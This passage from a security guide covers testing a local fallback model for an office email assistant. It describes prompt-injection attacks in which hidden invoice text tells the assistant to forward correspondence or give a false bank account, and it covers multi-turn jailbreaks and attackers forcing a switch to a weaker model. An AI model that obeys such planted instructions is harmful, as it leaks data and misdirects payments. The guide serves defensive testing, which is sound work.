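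The fallback receives the employee's request, the text of all six invoices and the record of the primary's tool calls. The hidden line is in there too. Unless the primary happened to remark on it, nothing shows that it rejected the line, so the fallback has to make the same decision again. If the primary obeyed such a line 0.16% of the time and the fallback 17%, as the implied rates for Argon and Nemotron would suggest, the chance that at least one of them obeyed would be

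1 − (1 − 0.0016) × (1 − 0.17)

or about 17%. The primary's excellent record gives the firm almost no protection once the second model reads the same text.

The conversation might also contain an employee's attempt at a jailbreak over several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 closed models in which both the attack success rates and the models' ranking differed between single-message and multi-turn attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate for single messages but the lowest of the 15, about 8%, for multi-turn attacks. An operator who ranked candidate fallbacks by single-message tests could therefore pick the wrong one to take over such a conversation.

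The fallback takes over the tools as well as the text. The application usually holds the mail server login and carries out any send command the current model issues. If the employee approved sending replies for this task while the hosted model was running, that approval may still apply after the switch. The permissions suited the hosted model's level of resistance to misuse, and they stay the same when a fallback with a different level takes over.

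Starting a new session for each email protects only partly against hidden instructions. OpenClaw does this for incoming Gmail messages, which keeps the text of one email out of the work on another. But OpenClaw warns that the agent keeps its tools and file access, so a hidden instruction in a single email can still make the agent use them.

The local model may also call its tools differently. Some local models write a tool request as ordinary text instead of using the proper format, and OpenClaw turns certain requests of this kind into real ones if the name exactly matches an available tool. Its troubleshooting notes advise operators against adding software that converts such text blindly, and there is also a security reason to avoid it. An invoice could contain a correctly written request to send mail, and a model that merely quoted the line in its summary might trigger the request, sending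 the mail even though the model had resisted the attack.

A setting that forces the model to call a tool on every turn could also cause trouble. OpenClaw offers it for local models that otherwise fail to call tools, but only for sessions in which every normal turn should include a call. In the email assistant, it would prevent the model from stopping to ask the employee about a suspicious invoice.

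The security vendor Penligent warns that silently switching models can change how an agent interprets instructions and chooses actions. The risk continues after the provider recovers, because the primary model then reads the fallback's messages as its own earlier messages. Suppose the fallback treated the white text as a genuine instruction and wrote that it would forward the correspondence "as accounts requested", but the turn ended before it did so. The hosted model might have ignored that instruction in an invoice, but it now appears as the model's own plan, with no mention of the supplier nearby.

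## Testing a fallback and deciding what it may do

The firm with the email assistant can test its own fallback in a few days. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, guidance from a non-profit best known for its lists of software security risks, advises organisations to test a third-party model by attacking it in the uses they have planned for it. It also warns that people can fine-tune a model to pass published benchmarks.

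The test should use the exact model file, template, settings, filters and tools that will run during an outage. The firm should decide before testing what counts as a failure and how many failures it will accept, because if it sets the limit after seeing the answers, it will be tempted to set it just above the number of failures found.

### Requests that need no tools

Plain harmful requests are the quickest to test. AdvBench and HarmBench are public sets with several hundred each, and AdvBench includes requests for phishing emails. At twenty seconds per answer, an office computer could answer 300 of them in under two hours. For jailbreaks in a single message, JailbreakBench has harmful requests and attack prompts, and FORTRESS has harder ones. The firm can also disguise requests of its own.

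Harmless prompts that sound dangerous show how often a model refuses legitimate requests. XSTest has 250 of them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and OR-Bench has many more. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a partial refusal on XSTest as compliance, which is reasonable for a general chat model. But half a summary of a bank's fraud warning might be useless to an employee, so the firm may want to count it as a refusal.

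Testing attacks that span several turns requires real conversations with the model, because each message depends on the last reply. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing models that had first refused a harmful request. The share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to roughly 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation, and kept falling in conversations that ran to level 101. Meanwhile, the user's own messages generally became safer, so a filter that checked only the latest message would have had less and less to catch. The long conversations covered only two starting prompts, so 45% is not a forecast for the firm's model. Still, a test that stops after three turns could easily miss most of the decline.

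Developers can read public test sets too, so a model may have seen AdvBench in training and learned to refuse those particular requests. The US standards institute NIST has started to test models on blind data for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, but the programme begins with large models that interpret images. The firm can run a cruder test by writing 50 requests of its own, about things its staff might ask for, and never publishing them. If the model refuses 98% of the public requests and 70% of the private ones, the public score is probably misleading, though the private requests may just be harder.

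### Hidden instructions and changes of model

To test the fallback against injected instructions, the firm needs a copy of the mailbox filled with invented correspondence and a mail tool that records messages without sending them. Each run gives the assistant an ordinary task, such as summarising an invoice, with an attacker's instruction somewhere in the material it reads. AgentDojo's office workspace is a good public example of this setup. The firm should record both whether the assistant carried out the attacker's instruction and whether it finished the task, because otherwise a fallback that crashes on every invoice would get a perfect score. In some runs, the owner should openly ask the assistant to forward the correspondence, to check that it hasn't stopped forwarding anything at all.

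Testing with a fixed list of attacks overstates a fallback model's resistance. OpenClaw cites published success rates above 80% for human attackers who adapt to leading defences. So somebody should spend at least an afternoon rewriting and retrying the attacks that nearly worked.

The firm can test a mid-conversation change of model by recording conversations with the hosted model and having the fallback write the next reply. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They compared the final reply each model wrote when another model had written the earlier replies to the one it wrote when the earlier replies were its own. On a test of following accumulated instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often when GPT-5-nano had written the earlier replies. GPT-5-nano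 succeeded 13.1 points more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written them. Of the 72 pairings of different models, 18 showed a significant effect, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

Khraishi and colleagues measured the quality of the work, not refusals, so their results don't show whether switching models mid-conversation would make the firm's fallback more or less likely to refuse. A hosted model's earlier refusal might make the fallback more likely to refuse too, while a long and helpful conversation might make it more likely to keep helping. They recommend running such a "handoff regression" before adding a fallback from another provider, and the firm could run one on conversations in which an attack is already under way.

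Recorded conversations are not enough to test a fallback that has tools, because its first action can change everything it sees afterwards. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, switched models partway through coding tasks and let the new model continue in a rebuilt copy of the environment. After an early switch from a larger model to a smaller one, 8% of the later steps in the original record still matched what happened, compared with 74% when the same model continued. The same-model comparison is worth copying because some of the difference between two runs is always noise. The experiment used two small models and no attacks, but the problem would be the same in a mailbox. To test the fallback there, the firm has to stop the hosted model after the sixth invoice and let the fallback actually open the seventh.

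*The Handoff Tax* (2026) includes a variation in which the new model receives one extra message saying that a different model did the preceding work. The firm could try this too, perhaps adding a reminder not to follow instructions inside invoices.

### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose the fallback resists all of 300 hidden instructions. If it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For n trials,

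p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 0.99% for 300 trials. A quick approximation is 3 divided by n. With 3 failures in 300, the observed rate is 1% and the upper bound is about 2.6%.

A bound of 1% still allows a real failure rate of 1%, which would give an attacker who sent 15 such invoices a 14% chance of at least one success, and one who sent 100 a 63% chance. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the firm would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

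The trials also have to be independent. Thirty requests sent ten times each are not 300 independent trials, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Repeating requests is still worthwhile, since answers vary at ordinary temperatures, but the firm should count each distinct request (or whole conversation) as one trial. For larger tests, NIST's AI 800-3 describes a regression that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. CAISI tried it on 22 models and found that it often gave more precise estimates than current techniques. Those tests measured knowledge and reasoning, but the method could also be used for refusals.

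No calculation can extend the bound to attacks unlike those in the test. If none of the 300 invoices contains forged chat markers, the result does not show how well the fallback resists them.

### Comparing the fallback with the primary

The firm should send the same prompts to both models, because this removes the luck of one model getting easier prompts. It should clear this with the hosted provider first, since hundreds of harmful requests from one account look like misuse. Suppose it sends 300 harmful requests, with these invented results:

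| | Fallback refuses | Fallback complies |
|---|---|---|
| Primary refuses | 273 | 18 |
| Primary complies | 3 | 6 |

The primary complies with 9 requests (3%) and the fallback with 24 (8%). The 279 requests on which they agree don't help show which is safer. The fallback does worse on 18 of the 21 on which they differ. If the models were equally safe, each of the 21 would be a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would occur about 0.15% of the time (exact McNemar's test). There is therefore little doubt that the fallback is more compliant on requests of this kind.

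How much more compliant is a separate matter. If b and c are the two kinds of disagreement, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(21 − 225/300) / 300 = 1.5 percentage points

The difference is therefore 5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 8. A firm that decided beforehand to accept a gap of up to 10 points can accept this fallback, but one that set the limit at 5 can't, because the true gap may well be larger than that.

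A small test can also miss a real difference. When the models disagree on fewer than six prompts, the exact test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, even if every disagreement favors the same model. A result of "no significant difference" after 30 prompts mostly means that the test was too small.

The same table shows what happens when an application sends refused requests to the fallback. The primary complies with 9 and the fallback with another 18, so users get 27 harmful answers. Attackers can also force a switch to a weaker model. In *RerouteGuard* (2026), an attack that did this raised the jailbreak success rate from 42.8% to 73.4%.

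Somebody has to decide which answers are harmful, and a model judge makes mistakes that matter most when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p, and the judge catches a share s of failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers, the measured rate is

s × p + f × (1 − p)

With p at 2%, s at 90% and f at 5%, the measured rate is 6.7%. The judge flags about 20 of 300 answers, and only about 5 of those are real failures. A person can read 20 answers in a morning, so a small firm should read every flagged answer itself, plus a random sample of the rest to see what the judge missed. Injection tests mostly avoid the judge's errors, because the mail tool's log records whether the assistant tried to send the correspondence.

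### When to test again

Some changes to a tested configuration are easy to overlook. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, lists silent provider updates and drift in system prompts among the changes that can weaken safety without altering the application's code. *AI Model Version Pinning*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends recording exact model versions so that such updates can be detected. The firm controls its local model file, which won't change by itself, but a hosted primary model can change without the firm's involvement. If it does, the earlier comparison between the two no longer holds.

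| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Model file, quantization level or fine-tuning | Everything |
| Server program, template, context length or cache format | Everything, after checking the exact text the model receives |
| System prompt or temperature | Harmful, harmless and injected requests |
| Guard model or its threshold | Harmful and harmless requests |
| A new tool or a wider permission | Injected instructions and switches during a task |
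| The primary model | The paired comparison and switches in mid-conversation |
| The trigger for the fallback | A sample of the requests that the new trigger would send |

A fixed set of 60 prompts is useful after an update that should have made no difference. It can reveal a serious fault but can't replace the full test, because even 60 clean results only put an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate.

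### What OWASP and NIST recommend

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard has the most relevant advice, which is almost exactly what the firm needs. According to its chapter on managing changes to models, *C03 モデルライフサイクル管理と変更管理 (Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control)*, read here in an unofficial Japanese translation with some items left in English, operators should repeat the original model's safety tests on a quantized model and keep the results with that file's version or checksum. At the strictest of the standard's three levels, a failed test blocks deployment unless a named person overrides it and records why.

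The fallback advice in the English text of *C03 Model Lifecycle Management* concerns hosted models. It requires operators to list each model's fallback and routing relationships. In high-risk work, they must also repeat security tests when a provider changes its model, version or routing. High-assurance systems should fail closed, or wait for explicit approval, if the provider doesn't reveal enough about which model is answering. The chapter doesn't require operators to compare a fallback with the primary model, so a firm could follow it carefully and still not know how much resistance to misuse it loses in an outage.

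In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) is third, and supply-chain risk is fourth. An untested local fallback with a mail tool carries all three risks.

NIST sought comments until March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide that is mainly about how to measure, through *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, expressly excludes refusal testing, adversarial testing and tests of agents. An operator can learn from these documents how to run a sound benchmark, but has to look elsewhere for most of what a fallback needs.

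### Whether permissions make alignment unimportant

Many security engineers would say the firm is testing the wrong thing, because the right words can always fool a model but have no effect on a permission check. If the mail program blocks messages to anyone outside the firm's list of contacts, the white text on the invoice can't get the correspondence to a stranger, whichever model is running. The firm could write that rule in an afternoon, and it would give more assurance than any practical number of test invoices.

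Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's 2026 list advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. OpenClaw calls the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer". It uses tool policies, approvals and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can touch) to guard against damage the operator would not accept. If these controls are sound, switching to a weaker model changes very little, because the controls stay the same.

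For actions, this argument is largely right if someone has set up the controls. OpenClaw's sandboxing is off unless the operator turns it on. The controls also have to distinguish good actions from bad ones, which is hard. If a hidden instruction tells the model to send a rival supplier's prices to the supplier's usual address, the message would pass a check against the contact list, because the supplier is presumably on it. Human approval can catch this if the screen shows the real recipient and attachments, taken from the message itself. If the model writes the description that the employee approves, a hijacked model can describe the message as a routine reply. An employee who approves fifty routine messages a day will also stop reading them closely.

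The argument fails when the text itself is harmful. The fake bank email is harmful once it is on the screen, because the employee can copy it into any mail program. An attacker could also hide a line instructing the assistant to give a different bank account in its summary of the invoice. The assistant would need only permission to display text, and an employee authorized to make payments would send the money to the attacker. In a public chat service, where someone in distress may ask about ways to hurt themselves, nearly all the danger comes from the text, and a sandbox doesn't reduce it.

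So how much weight to give alignment depends on how much of the possible damage can come from text that somebody reads and uses. Alignment can matter little for an agent whose every important action passes a strict check. It matters moderately for the email assistant, and adding more rules about tools won't make it irrelevant.

### What can answer during an outage

An operator who doubts a fallback has several choices besides installing it as it is:

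| What answers | What it protects | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A second hosted model, tested equally | Full service, with that provider's safeguards | Another contract, another company that sees the data, no help when the internet is down |
| A local model with a guard model | Service without a network, and some openly harmful text | Memory, false alarms, and hidden instructions that look routine |
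| A local model without tools | Mail and files, which the model can't send or change | Less useful work, and misleading text |
| A fixed answer without a model | Nearly everything, as there is no model to manipulate | Only facts the application already holds |
| Failing closed | The same, with the least to build | The work stops |

The second hosted model is the best replacement when the application has to keep working normally. If two services are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their outages are independent, both will be down at once for less than an hour a year. The outages may not be independent if both services run in the same cloud. Testing the second model as thoroughly as the first is also important, because hosted models differ so much in how well they resist attack.

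Solomon Neas's *Local LLM Fallback*, a practitioner's guide unrelated to the Igris page of the same name, argues for keeping local models out of the main fallback chain. Neas gives them narrow jobs, such as sorting a notice into "skip", "summarize" or "escalate", and sends ambiguous items and answers with a stated confidence below 0.80 to the main model. The confidence threshold offers little protection against an attacker, who can tell the model to write 0.99. Limiting the model to a fixed list of labels protects much better, because a hidden instruction can at worst make it pick the wrong label. During an outage the main model is unavailable, so uncertain items would have to wait for a person.

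A local model without tools can still influence agents that have them. OpenClaw recommends using a reader agent without tools to summarise untrusted mail for the main agent. The summary can include an attacker's instruction from the mail, so the main agent should treat it as untrusted too. In OpenClaw, agents can also message each other by default, and an empty list of permitted pairs allows all of them. If an operator removes the reader's mail tool but leaves this setting unchanged, the reader might ask another agent to send the mail.

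A fixed answer can still be useful. *Add a deterministic fallback*, a programming lesson, replaces a generated summary of someone's day with a sentence built from stored figures for minutes worked and tasks completed. The test is to stop the model server and press the same button. For the email assistant, the equivalent would be a list of new messages with senders, times and attachments.

A system that fails closed returns a controlled error and keeps the request for later. An attacker who causes an outage can then stop the work for a while but does not gain access to a weaker model. A SitePoint guide to hybrid routing uses the same method in the other direction, to stop private data that only a local model may see from going to a hosted one. In both cases, the code raises an error if the approved model is unavailable, and the user sees a plain message. Operators should test this behavior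 too, because a gateway's general fallback setting can silently override it.

### The choice for the email assistant

The firm can set different rules for different situations. It should fail closed when the provider rejects the login, and it should not retry refused requests on the fallback model. Both events are more likely than an ordinary outage to involve misuse.

If suppliers can wait a few hours for a reply, a local model without tools is probably the best choice for an ordinary outage. It would start a new session for each email, without the hosted model's conversation, and write a summary beside the original message. Ordinary code, not the model, should compare the bank account on the invoice with the one on file. Employees would send replies themselves. The main remaining risks would be the fake bank email and misleading summaries, so the firm would still have to test refusals,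 jailbreaks, harmless look-alikes and hidden lines meant to distort a summary. A guard model would be worth adding only if those tests produced many openly harmful answers. The firm could skip the tests with mail tools attached, which take the most work.

If the assistant has to send mail during an outage, the firm should pay for a second hosted model, run the full test on it, and keep the contact list and approvals in place for both models. Letting the 8-billion-parameter model send mail would be hard to justify even after 300 clean trials, because strangers can keep sending invoices and one successful attack could expose a month of correspondence.

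When the provider recovers, the application should resume from the hosted model's record of the conversation and leave out whatever the local model wrote. An employee can paste in anything worth keeping.
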